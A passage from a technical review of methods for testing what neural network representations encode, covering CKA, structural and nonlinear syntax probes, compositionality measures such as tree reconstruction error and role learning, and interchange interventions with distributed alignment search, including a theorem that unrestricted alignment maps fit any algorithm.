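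Some researchers want a measure to ignore linear maps, because the next layer's weights can undo such a map and leave the output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues reply that the map can still affect training. With the usual random starting weights, rotating a layer's activations leaves the distribution of training outcomes unchanged, but stretching some directions changes it. Networks with different random starts also develop similar directions of greatest variation, which a measure cannot detect if it ignores the relative scale of directions.

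They therefore recommend *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which ignores rotations and overall scale but not other linear maps. For matrices whose columns average zero, its linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It compares the dot products between examples in one network with those in the other. They report that CKA matches up the corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starts, which earlier measures failed to do.

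CKA can distinguish the two sets of 16 vectors, but only slightly. When each set is compared with the truth tables alone, the random vectors score roughly 0.46 on average and the vectors that contain the tables score roughly 0.55. Because vectors with no logic in them score 0.46, it is worth computing a random baseline before interpreting CKA on a small set of examples.

### Syntax trees as distances

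*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced the structural probe to test whether a network arranges the words of a sentence like the nodes of its syntax tree, where distance is the number of links between two words. Hewitt's blog post about the method, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", in which "chef" is one link from "was" and "store" is four links from it. A model that based distance on word order would put "store" next to "was".

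The probe is a single matrix $B$, which defines a squared distance between the vectors of words $i$ and $j$:

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^{\top}\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big).$$

Training adjusts $B$ so that these squared distances match the tree distances as closely as possible, using the same $B$ for every sentence. The predicted tree for a new sentence is the one that connects all its words with the smallest total distance.

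Squared distances suit trees well. If each link in a tree has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, each word can be placed by starting at the root and taking a step of length 1 in the direction of every link on the way to that word. The difference between two words' positions then consists of one step for each link between them, so by the Pythagorean theorem the squared distance equals the number of links. The ordinary distance is the square root of that number.

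Hewitt and Manning measured the share of tree links that the probe got right on the Penn Treebank. Linking each word to the next one gives 48.9%. ELMo's word vectors with an untrained recurrent layer on top gave 59.8%, the trained first layer of ELMo gave 77.0%, and the best layer of BERT-large gave 82.5%. The same untrained layer came within a few points of ELMo in some of the tagging experiments, so the structural probe separates trained from untrained representations much more clearly than those experiments do. Accuracy stopped improving once $B$ kept 64 or 128 dimensions, although the vectors have 768 or 1,024.

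This is good evidence that one linear map brings many sentences' vectors close to the shape of their trees. Hewitt and Manning accept that a deep network would almost certainly parse more accurately from the same vectors, but such a decoder would not test that claim. Restricting the map to be linear does not determine what information the probe uses, as the probe's lower scores on Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's nonsense sentences suggest.

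### A nonlinear probe that finds the same trees

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, doubt that a linear map recovers all the syntax that BERT encodes. They replace the probe's distance with nonlinear ones that have the same number of trainable weights. The most successful uses a radial basis function (RBF):

$$d_{\mathrm{rbf}}(h_i,h_j)^2 = 2 - 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert Bh_i - Bh_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

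This distance grows with the linear one but levels off for words that are far apart. The table gives results for the last layer of multilingual BERT. The correlation compares the order of the predicted distances with the order of the true ones.

| Language | Links, linear (%) | Links, polynomial (%) | Links, RBF (%) | Correlation, linear | Correlation, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 50.1 | 61.0 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
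| English | 58.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 0.738 | 0.721 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 57.1 | 63.1 | 0.756 | 0.738 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 67.6 | 71.9 | 0.703 | 0.692 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 54.4 | 57.0 | 0.512 | 0.538 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 55.3 | 61.7 | 0.678 | 0.684 |

The RBF probe recovers significantly more links in all six languages. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly. *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (Pal and Pawar, 2024) also finds an RBF probe more effective than a linear one on BERT.

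That conclusion does not follow from the RBF results. For any given $B$, a larger linear distance always means a larger RBF distance, so both rank the pairs of words in the same order. The predicted tree and the correlation depend only on this order. Using the trained RBF probe's $B$ with linear distances would therefore give the same trees, with the same 62.8% of links correct in English. So a linear map that does this well exists, but training the linear probe did not find it.

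The difference must come from how the probes were trained. White and colleagues note that the RBF distance makes training concentrate on nearby words, which would help with links and could hurt the correlation over all pairs. In addition, their formula for the linear baseline uses the unsquared distance, though Hewitt and Manning had found that squared distances work better.

The polynomial probe is a fairer test of nonlinear encoding because it can change the order of the distances. It recovered more links than the linear probe in English and Tamil but fewer in the other four languages. The experiment still shows that a linear probe can miss real structure, since the linear baseline missed trees that were available to it. A low score may reflect the loss function used in training as well as the class of maps.

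### When an input change has a matching operation

A test can also ask whether a change to the input corresponds to an operation on the representation. Sun studies this for colour. If $\psi$ takes an image to its features and $\tau$ rotates its hue, one looks for an operation $\rho$ on the features such that

$$\rho(\psi(s)) = \psi(\tau s)$$

for every image $s$. Applying $\rho$ to the features of a red square should give the features that the network would have computed for the square in its new colour.

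Such an operation exists exactly when inputs that share a vector still share one after the change:

$$\psi(s_1) = \psi(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \psi(\tau s_1) = \psi(\tau s_2).$$

If a change gives different vectors to two inputs that had the same one, $\rho$ would have to map one vector to two. If no change does this, $\rho$ can map each input's vector to the vector of its changed version. Applying $\rho$ for one change and then for another gives the vector of the twice-changed input, so the operations combine correctly.

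Sun gives a small example in which a property is perfectly readable but the operation does not exist. Suppose the input is a pair $(u,v)$ and the network keeps only $u$. A decoder can read $u$ exactly, but if the change swaps $u$ and $v$, the new vector should be $v$, which the network has discarded.

An injective encoding always meets the condition, because it never merges inputs. A matching operation, like a decoder, therefore always exists for such an encoding, and the test is informative only when the operation is restricted to a class. Sun proves that, for a linear encoding, a linear operation exists exactly when the change never brings discarded information back into the part that the network keeps.

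In trained vision networks, a single linear operation for the whole colour circle often works badly. At five sites, the best such operation Sun compared was less accurate than leaving the features unchanged. A method that used a separate rule for each 40-degree segment of the circle was 1.6 to 15.9 times as accurate as leaving them unchanged. A researcher who tried only global operations at these sites might have concluded that the features did not support the change.

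Sun also checked what the operations do to the rest of the network. Let $z$ be the features of the original image, $z_\tau$ those of the changed image, $G$ the operation under test, and $F$ the later computation that reads the features. The *transfer* score is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert F(Gz) - F(z_\tau)\rVert}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert F(z) - F(z_\tau)\rVert}.$$

It is 1 if the operation has the same effect as changing the image itself, 0 if it is no better than doing nothing, and negative if it is worse.

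One operation was a random rotation that Sun had not fitted to any data. At 15 of 42 sites, it beat every other operation, including those fitted to the real hue change, on a geometric measure called the projection score. But its transfer was negative at every one of them, and a detector using the altered features found none of the correct objects ($F_1 = 0.000$). A rotation preserves all lengths and distances among the vectors it acts on, so an operation can belong to a narrow class and have a high geometric score but still be useless.

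Among operations of the same family, the projection score correlated strongly with transfer (0.93). It is unreliable for comparing very different kinds of operation, which researchers would need to do to choose a class.

### Choosing a class

A common argument for linear decoders is that the next layer starts by multiplying its input by a matrix, so it can readily use information in linear form. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, call this a reasonable approximation in many cases but point out that most steps between layers also include nonlinear functions. A linear probe can therefore underestimate what the next layer can extract. They ask researchers who want to know what information is usable to explain why their decoder resembles the computation that would use it.

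White and colleagues try to do this for BERT. Its attention mechanism sets how much one word draws on another by taking the exponential of a dot product, which is proportional to an RBF when the vectors have length 1. They suggest that the RBF probe does well because it resembles how BERT uses its vectors. The argument is only suggestive, because attention can use different matrices for the two words while the probe uses one, and because no attention layer takes the final-layer vectors they tested as input. On the second point, they reply that BERT's layers mostly pass information along unchanged, so the final vectors should resemble the earlier ones.

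Ivanova and colleagues think that the choice should depend on what the researcher wants to find out, and their advice differs for five goals:

- To find out whether a property can be predicted at all, use an unrestricted decoder. It will not show how the network encodes the property, just as decoding objects from activity in the retina would not show that the retina recognises objects.
- To compare two descriptions of the same activations, predict the activations from each description and see which explains more of their variation. Both descriptions might be equally easy to decode.
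- To find activity to alter in an intervention, any decoder will do in principle. They know of no systematic evidence that simpler ones find causes more often.
- To find out whether later layers could use a property, imitate what those layers compute, or measure how complex the decoder has to be.
- To discover how the network has organised the property, treat the form of the map as the hypothesis. The simpler the map, the more interesting a success.

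Most adequacy tests have the last of these goals. The class should therefore come from a claim about the encoding, fixed before the test, and a failure counts against only that claim. If a structural probe fails, the representation may still encode syntax in another form.

### Is linear encoding the rule?

Many researchers justify linear decoders with the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 447 papers that used the term in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. They argue that many of these papers assume the hypothesis without testing it.

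They distinguish a strong version, in which networks use directions to represent *all* their features, from a weak version, in which networks represent *some* features this way. The strong version has several counterexamples. Language models arrange the days of the week and the months in circles, and some arrange the numbers in an addition problem along a spiral. One kind of recurrent network uses concentric layers to represent a token's position.

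Many studies support the weak version, having found linear encodings of the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, truthfulness, political perspective and many other features. But the weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because finding a nonlinear feature does not rule out linear ones elsewhere. It also gives little reason to expect that the next feature studied will be linear. In two language models, researchers found linear encodings for relations whose terms often appear together in text, such as a country and its capital, but not for rarer pairings, such as a company and its chief executive.

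The theoretical case is also narrower than its use suggests. The main proofs that Lee and colleagues review concern the last layer of a language model, which computes the probability of the next token $y$ after the text $x$ as

$$P(y\mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{emb}(x)^{\top}\mathrm{unemb}(y)\big).$$

The vector $\mathrm{emb}(x)$ goes straight into a dot product here, so a linear arrangement is useful. The proofs do not cover earlier layers, whose outputs go through further nonlinear steps.

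Even for a single network, the result can depend on how researchers describe the feature. Nanda and colleagues tested a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99% in the fourth layer. One can work out a piece's colour from whether it belongs to that player and whose turn it is. If the model encodes these two facts as separate directions, their four combinations lie at the corners of a square, with each colour at two diagonally opposite corners. A linear probe for colour then fails, even though the model linearly encodes everything needed to work it out.

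Lee and colleagues propose that any claim of linear encoding should name the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the dataset. In adequacy tests, then, a linear probe's success on one kind of sentence or one layer is not a reason to trust linear probes on others, and a failure may only show that the researcher defined the feature wrongly.

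## Restricting the rule of combination in tests of compositional structure

A transformation class limits the map between a network's vectors and the target structure. A test of compositional structure also requires choosing a rule that combines the vectors of the parts into the vector of the whole. If any rule is allowed, the test is again uninformative. For example, the operation $\sqcap$, defined by decoding and re-encoding, satisfied every law of logic on random vectors.

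### Tree reconstruction error

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, assumes that the structure of each input is known. Every input $x$ comes with a *derivation* $d$, a tree of the basic parts, or *primitives*, that make it up. For a picture of a red circle, it might be $\langle \text{red}, \text{circle}\rangle$. The researcher chooses a rule of combination $*$, such as vector addition, and a distance $\delta$ that is zero only between identical vectors. Each primitive $d_i$ gets an adjustable vector $\eta_i$, and the rule combines these vectors up the tree:

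$$\hat{E}_\eta(d_i) = \eta_i, \qquad \hat{E}_\eta(\langle d, d'\rangle) = \hat{E}_\eta(d) * \hat{E}_\eta(d').$$

The *tree reconstruction error* (TRE) is the average distance between these reconstructions and the network's own representations $E(x_i)$, for the best choice of $\eta$:

$$\mathrm{TRE} = \min_{\eta}\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta\big(E(x_i),\, \hat{E}_\eta(d_i)\big).$$

Nobody has to say in advance what the vector for "red" is. The fit finds whichever vector works best across all the red objects.

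Unlike a probe, which predicts the structure from the vectors, this method reconstructs the vectors from the structure, so its error includes anything in the vectors that the structure doesn't explain. For the vectors with truth tables in four entries and random numbers in the other 60, the TRE will be high even though a linear decoder recovers the tables perfectly. A high TRE therefore does not rule out compositional structure in part of the vector.

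Andreas lets the researcher fit the rule along with the primitives, but warns against fitting it too freely. If every input has its own derivation, a rule can achieve zero error by mapping the parts' vectors to whatever vector the network gives the whole. As with decoders, this fails if the network gives two parts, such as "red" and "blue", the same vector but gives the wholes containing them different vectors. Andreas concludes that committing to a restricted rule beforehand is "essentially inevitable".

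*Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) takes the vectors for the parts of a phrase from the language model itself and fits only the rule for combining them, which must come from a stated class of functions.

### Four coloured shapes

The table gives two sets of vectors for four objects. They differ only in the vector for the blue square.

| Object | First set | Second set | Best additive fit to the second set |
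|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Red square | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Blue circle | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Blue square | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) |

Addition fits the first set exactly, with (1, 0) for red, (0, 1) for circle, and (0, 0) for both blue and square. It cannot fit the second set, because under addition the vectors for the red circle and the blue square must have the same sum as those for the red square and the blue circle, since each pair contains every primitive once. In the second set, these sums are (3, 3) and (1, 1). The best fit is off by 0.5 in both entries for every object, which gives a squared error of 0.5 per object and 2 in total.

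A rule that works as a lookup table has zero error on both sets, so its error does not distinguish them. Even an additive rule can fit any four vectors if it is given just one extra vector that applies only to blue squares.

Even plain addition is a weak test with only four objects, because it has three independent vectors to fit them. If the objects' vectors are random, it still accounts on average for two thirds of their variation around the mean. With ten colours and ten shapes, it has 19 independent vectors to fit 100 objects, and the average for random vectors falls to 18%. A good fit is therefore stronger evidence of compositional structure when the combinations greatly outnumber the parts.

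*Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) applies the idea of a control task to TRE. It divides the error for an image's real attributes by the error for randomly assigned ones. This corrects for some representations being easier to decompose than others, whatever the attributes.

Addition can also miss compositional structure. Suppose the vectors for "p and q", "p and not q", "not p and q" and "not p and not q" are their truth tables, 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001. Multiplying the parts' truth tables entry by entry gives each vector exactly. For example, "p and q" is 1100 times 1010, which is 1000. Addition accounts for two thirds of the variation, no more than it would on average for four random vectors. As with a failed structural probe, this failure is evidence only against the rule being tested.

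### Compositionality, learning and generalisation

Andreas used TRE to study how networks learn. In one experiment, a network saw two images of handwritten digits that shared some property, such as being green with a heavy stroke, and had to decide whether a third image had it too. Andreas measured the TRE of the network's vectors for these properties, with addition as the rule of combination, and compared it with the mutual information between the vectors and the images. Both rose early in training and later fell, with a correlation of 0.70 over ten runs. Andreas considers this consistent with the idea that networks first fit their data and then compress it into a compositional form. But a network that gave every input the same vector would have zero mutual information and zero TRE, so the two may be correlated partly because both tend to fall when the vectors distinguish less between inputs.

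A second experiment compared TRE with human judgements of two-word phrases. Phrases with a high TRE tended to have meanings that people found hard to predict from the words, but the correlation between TRE and rated compositionality was modest ($\rho = -0.34$). TRE was low for "application form" and "polo shirt" and high for "lip service" and "nest egg".

The third experiment tested whether compositional codes generalise better. Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks, each with a speaker that described two objects in a short string of characters and a listener that had to reconstruct them. A third of the possible object pairs never appeared in training. Because order matters in these messages, the rule of combination was $A\theta + B\theta'$, with matrices $A$ and $B$ fitted to the data.

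Codes with a lower TRE had a smaller gap between training and test reward ($r = 0.50$), but they also earned less reward overall ($r = 0.57$ between TRE and reward). Many of the low-error codes were trivial, such as those in which the speaker sent the same message for every input. A code can also generalise without a low TRE. One pair of networks with a TRE of 4.30 earned a test reward of 0.61, while another with a TRE of 2.96 earned 0.59. We can therefore conclude little from a low TRE without evidence that the representations distinguish their inputs.

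### Learning the roles of symbols

Adding one vector per word loses the order of the words. One remedy is to multiply each word's vector by a vector for its *role*, such as "first word", before adding. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, approximate the representation of a sequence $s$ as

$$\hat{E}(s) = W\sum_{t} f_t \otimes r_t + b,$$

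where $f_t$ is the vector for the symbol at position $t$, $r_t$ is the vector for its role, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. $W$ and $b$ fit the result to the size of the network's own vectors. Earlier work by McCoy and colleagues required a researcher to specify the roles. Here a second network, ROLE, learns them. It reads the sequence and gives each symbol a mixture of up to 50 role vectors, with a penalty that pushes it towards choosing just one.

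Soulos and colleagues applied ROLE to a recurrent network trained on SCAN, an artificial language of commands. The network's encoder turns a command such as "jump opposite left" into 100 numbers, and its decoder turns these into actions, here two left turns and a jump. The network got 98.47% of test commands right. To evaluate ROLE, they gave its approximation of the encoder's output to the network's own decoder and counted how often the actions were still correct.

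The learned roles scored 94.8%. Restricting each word to exactly one role and refitting the other vectors gave a score of 92.4%. The best of the six hand-designed schemes, which defined a word's role by its two neighbours, scored 44.0%. Counting positions from the left scored 6.7%, and ignoring roles scored 4.5%.

It is unclear how much of the jump from 44% to over 90% comes from ROLE's extra freedom. The sum is a tight restriction. ROLE used only 16 of its 50 roles, so with SCAN's 13 words there are at most 208 word–role products from which to build the vectors of 20,910 commands. The assignment of roles is much less restricted. A choice among 16 roles carries 4 bits per word, or about 29 bits for a command of average length, and 14.4 bits are enough to identify one command in the whole set. In principle, the roles could therefore encode the entire command.

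In practice they vary far less than that. Soulos and colleagues wrote 47 rules by hand that predict every role correctly in 98.7% of commands, whereas there could be as many as 151,688 rules if each word in each context needed its own. This is good evidence that ROLE did not simply memorise. Still, some of the rules depend on much more than a word's position. In commands joined by "and", for example, the role of "opposite" in the first half depends on whether that half ends in "thrice". Roles like this already contain some of the combining that the sum is supposed to explain. Fitting ROLE to a network trained to give arbitrary outputs for the same commands would show how much of ROLE's score such roles can produce by themselves.

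Soulos and colleagues also edited individual constituents. They took the network's vector for "jump opposite left", subtracted the product for "opposite" and its role, and added the one for "around". The decoder should then output alternating left turns and jumps. They report high accuracy even after several edits in a row. This test is harder to pass than one that replaces the whole vector, because an exact copy of the encoder would pass the latter without revealing any structure. But the edits are not always local, because the 47 rules sometimes require new roles for the unchanged words.

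ROLE found much less compositional structure in four networks that encode English sentences. On InferSent, ROLE's squared error was $4.05 \times 10^{-4}$, compared with $4.34 \times 10^{-4}$ for a scheme that ignores word order. On Skip-thought, that scheme did slightly better than ROLE. Soulos and colleagues conclude that the results provide no evidence that these networks have compositional structure. ROLE's success on SCAN is more informative because some flexible fits fail.

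### Charging for the rule

Instead of fixing the rule, one can allow any rule and count its length against it. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, do this with Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs something. They assume that the shortest program for a set of representations $Z$ first writes a "sentence" of discrete symbols for each vector, then applies a rule $f$ that turns sentences into vectors, and finally corrects the errors. If $W$ now stands for the sentences and $p_w$ for their probability distribution, the total length is

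$$K(Z) = K(p_w) + K(W \mid p_w) + K(f) + K(Z \mid W, f),$$

and compositionality is the ratio

$$C(Z) = \frac{K(Z)}{K(f) + K(Z \mid W, f)}.$$

The score is high when the vectors express a lot and a short rule rebuilds them accurately from the sentences. A lookup table is allowed, but its length lowers the score. With ten words and five-word sentences, it needs 100,000 entries, while a rule that gives each word a vector and joins the vectors needs ten. The numerator keeps Andreas's trivial speaker from scoring high, because representations that are all the same have almost no complexity.

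The effect of the rule's length on the score also depends on the number of examples, which makes scores hard to compare. Suppose there are ten colours and ten shapes, every stored vector takes 100 bits, and there are no errors to correct. An additive rule stores 20 vectors, or 2,000 bits, and a table stores 100, or 10,000 bits. Identifying the object in each example takes about 6.6 bits. Ignoring the few bits needed for $p_w$ and the instruction to add, 1,000 examples give a score of 4.3 for the additive vectors and 1.7 for the arbitrary ones in the table. With 10,000 examples, the scores are 34.2 and 7.6, so the arbitrary vectors score higher than the additive ones do with 1,000. If each example also needs some correction, the effect of the rule's length vanishes as the number of examples grows. Whitney and colleagues found that description length depends on sample size in a similar way.

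$K$ is uncomputable, so Elmoznino and colleagues calculate $C(Z)$ only for artificial representations whose generating rule they know. For real systems, they take the sentences as given and estimate the remaining terms with the online code used for probes. They tested languages that two networks had developed to communicate about objects. Ordinary training gave a score of 1, the minimum, which they interpret as an entirely arbitrary language. Periodically resetting the networks and training them on the previous generation's language gave a higher score. The online code can only overestimate the true complexity, so even with a score of 1, there may be a shorter rule that their learner did not find.

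They also compared five natural languages, using a multilingual model's sentence vectors to represent meanings. The scores were nearly equal, with Japanese slightly ahead. The comparison assumes that all five languages are equally expressive, and its results depend on how the model encodes sentences from each language.

Without supplying the parts' meanings or the form of the rule, Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, measure how much information the best compressed model of a whole adds to the best models of its parts. For example, if two programs each contain the same block of code once, defining that block as a function becomes worthwhile only when the programs are combined. They apply the measure to strings and images, where it detects structure of any kind. An adequacy test checks for one particular structure, so it would still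 need a specified target.

### Leaving combinations out

Testing the rule on held-out combinations is easier. An additive rule fitted to the red circle, red square and blue circle predicts that the blue square is at $(1,0) + (0,1) - (1,1) = (0,0)$. This is exactly right for the first set of vectors. For the second, the squared error is 8, compared with a total of 2 when the rule is fitted to all four objects. A lookup table gives no prediction for the blue square. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues regard generalisation to new sentences as a proxy for the simplicity of the rule, although a complicated rule will also generalise if it happens to be built into the decoder.

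A combination of concepts can be new to the fitted rule or new to the network, and these test different things. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, withheld combinations from the rule. They took 2,458 sentences labelled with concepts such as "location" and "genre", and averaged the sentence vectors for each of the 90 combinations of concepts. They fitted one vector per concept to 89 of these averages, predicted the remaining one by adding its concepts' vectors, and repeated this with each combination left out in turn. As a baseline, they shuffled which concepts went with which vectors.

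They report that additive structure grows stronger during training and in deeper layers but declines at the top layer. The shuffled baseline shows whether the concepts are related to the vectors at all, but not that the network combines concepts, because sentences about the same concept also share words. Addition could not have explained differences between sentences with the same concepts, and averaging hides those differences.

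In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) predicted the vector for a compound such as "bookstore" from the vectors for "book" and "store". With plain addition, which has no parameters to fit, the average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors was 0.854 for Mistral's embedding model. For 10,000 invented compounds such as "zoodough", which were probably new to the model, it was 0.862.

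High similarity alone can be misleading. BERT reached 0.891, but its vectors for unrelated compounds are also very similar. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how far the predictions differed from random pairs, BERT scored 0.289 and Mistral's model scored 0.829. Nagar and colleagues suggest that compositionality comes from the architecture and not from the training data. Their experiment cannot show this, because they tested only trained networks. Also, the written word "zoodough" contains "zoo" and "dough", so a network that merely averaged the pieces of its input would do well.

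A new combination may also be equivalent to one the network saw in training. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions to strings of letters, then tested them on new sequences. Some of these sequences are equivalent. For example, sorting the letters and then taking the most frequent one gives the same result as taking the most frequent one and then sorting. A network trained on the first sequence can pass a test on the second by reusing what it learned.

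Pruthi and colleagues grouped sequences whose outputs matched on at least 1% of inputs. Networks that gave only the final answer got 70% right when every test sequence shared a group with a training sequence, but only 4% when the training and test sets had no groups in common. In a separate task built from random letter substitutions, where practically no two sequences were equivalent, these networks scored zero on new combinations. Networks trained to write out each intermediate result were almost perfect on that task, though they did worse when functions appeared in positions that had been rare in training.

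These experiments measure outputs rather than representations, but adequacy tests have the same problem. If a network gives equivalent formulas nearly the same vector, a decoder can get "not p or not q" right by reusing the truth table it memorised for "not (p and q)". To test whether the decoder's rule extends to new truth functions, the researcher has to hold out from training every formula that has a given truth table.

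## Tests that intervene on the network

Most of the tests described so far fit a map to stored activations. Researchers can also change the activations while a network is running and check whether its output changes as a hypothesised algorithm predicts. Many hoped that such tests would avoid the problem of powerful decoders, because the network's own later layers have to produce the output. If a network's vectors contain truth tables that its next layer does not use, a decoder can still read them, but replacing one table with another leaves the output unchanged, so the network fails the test. Interventions also address Chalmers's reply to Putnam, since they show what a system would have done from other states.

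### Swapping one step of a computation

The standard example is the *hierarchical equality task*. The input is two pairs of items, and the answer is "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm compares the items in each pair, then compares the two results.

To test whether a network uses this algorithm, we run the network on two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. We then repeat the base run with one intermediate result copied from the source run. Researchers call this an *interchange intervention*. The table shows what the algorithm predicts when we copy the result for the first pair.

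| Run | Items | First pair equal? | Second pair equal? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0, 0, 1 | yes | no | no |
| Source | 1, 0, 1, 1 | no | yes | no |
| Base with the source's first result | 0, 0, 0, 1 | no | no | yes |

Neither original run gives "yes", so copying a finished answer from one run to the other could not produce the predicted output.

Geiger and colleagues give the weights of a small network that implements this algorithm. Its first two hidden units compute $\max(0, x_1-x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2-x_1)$, which are equal exactly when $x_1 = x_2$. The next two units do the same for the second pair. The four units hold (0, 0, 0, 1) for the base and (1, 0, 0, 0) for the source. Copying the first two values from the source into the base gives (1, 0, 0, 1), which changes the network's output to "yes".

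*Causal abstraction* generalises this. Let $\mathcal{L}_i$ be the network under an intervention $i$, and let $\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$ be the algorithm under the matching intervention. If $\tau$ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, the requirement is

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same values as intervening on the algorithm. This requirement resembles the compositional criterion, except that interventions replace the operations that combine sentences.

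### Distributed alignment search

In a trained network, the result for the first pair may be spread over many units. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for new coordinates that separate it out. It uses an alignment map $\phi$, which must be invertible so that altered coordinates can be turned back into activations. The method works as follows:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of new coordinates that will stand for each variable.
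2. Run the network on a base and a source, and apply $\phi$ to both vectors at that layer.
3. In the base's new coordinates, replace those that stand for the variable with the source's.
4. Apply $\phi^{-1}$ to get an ordinary activation vector, and let the rest of the network run on it.
5. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust $\phi$ to make the predicted output more probable. The network's weights stay fixed.

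After many such pairs, the researcher tests $\phi$ on new pairs. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of outputs that match the algorithm's.

Unlike a probe, an alignment map writes to the network as well as reading from it, because $\phi^{-1}$ determines the vector that the later layers receive. The researcher also trains the map on answers that the algorithm computed. A flexible enough map might therefore compute the right answer itself and then produce activations that make the network output it.

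### A perfect alignment for every algorithm

Sutter and colleagues prove that this can always happen if $\phi$ may be any invertible function. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- There are only countably many possible inputs, as with text or digital images.
- Every layer keeps different inputs apart.
- At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation vector that makes the network produce it.
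- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task has an alignment map with an IIA of 100%. The result covers all interventions that copy in values from other runs, including runs that already contain such interventions.

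The proof is easiest to follow for a single variable at one layer. Only countably many activation vectors occur there, while each coordinate can take uncountably many values. So $\phi$ can give every vector new coordinates so that *each coordinate alone* identifies the original vector, and therefore the input. This applies the inversion proof to each coordinate separately.

After a swap between two different inputs, one coordinate identifies the source and the others identify the base. No unaltered input produces this mixture, so we can still choose where $\phi^{-1}$ sends it. Because the mixture identifies both inputs, it determines what the algorithm would output after the swap. By the third assumption, some activation vector makes the network give that output. Because the network is continuous, uncountably many nearby vectors do too, and $\phi^{-1}$ can send the mixture to one that is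 not yet in use.

If nobody alters a vector, it comes back unchanged, and the network gives the right answer because it solves the task. The full proof repeats the construction layer by layer, using the spare neurons to carry earlier values forward.

In the example from the table, $\phi^{-1}$ receives a mixture that identifies the inputs 0001 and 1011, and returns a vector for which the network outputs "yes". The map makes all the comparisons, and the network only turns the vector into an answer. The same construction works for every algorithm that solves the task, so a perfect IIA under an unrestricted map cannot show which one the network uses.

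The theorem applies only to networks that already solve the task, although the paper's abstract says that any network can be mapped to any algorithm. Evidence about networks that cannot solve the task comes from experiments.

### Aligning untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues first trained small networks, with three layers of 16 units, on hierarchical equality, using four items that were each a list of four numbers. The networks got over 99% of answers right. The experiments compared three kinds of alignment map: the identity, which swaps individual neurons; rotations, which they call linear maps; and reversible neural networks, which are nonlinear but easy to invert.

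Of the three algorithms they tested, one computes both equalities before the final answer, and another computes only the first. With rotations, IIA for these two algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the network represents the equalities in its earlier layers. With the nonlinear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence of where the equalities are represented.

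The third algorithm, "identity of first argument", copies the first item and then computes the answer in one step. Its IIA stayed around 50% with all three kinds of map, which is about chance for a yes-or-no task. The paper attributes this to the limited capacity of the nonlinear map, because further experiments suggest that the hidden layers do encode the first item. This is plausible because a swap requires comparing the new first item with the old second item, and if the network has already made its comparison, the map must make a new one. But the result also shows that a map flexible enough to fit two algorithms almost perfectly in every layer can still fail on a third, so the test was not completely uninformative with these maps.

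For the algorithm that computes both equalities, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% on held-out pairs with randomly initialised networks. The map had therefore learned something general about the task and had not just memorised its training examples. The theorem does not cover these networks, because they do not solve the task.

The second set of experiments used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task, indirect object identification, is to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. If we copy this variable's value from a sentence in which the first person named is the giver, the answer should change to "Kristi".

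Only the 160- and 410-million-parameter models learned the task. The nonlinear map nevertheless aligned the algorithm with untrained models of every size, with an IIA of 100%. It also aligned the algorithm with the fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which cannot do the task, though less accurately than with their untrained versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the vectors of small models become too similar to one another late in training, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

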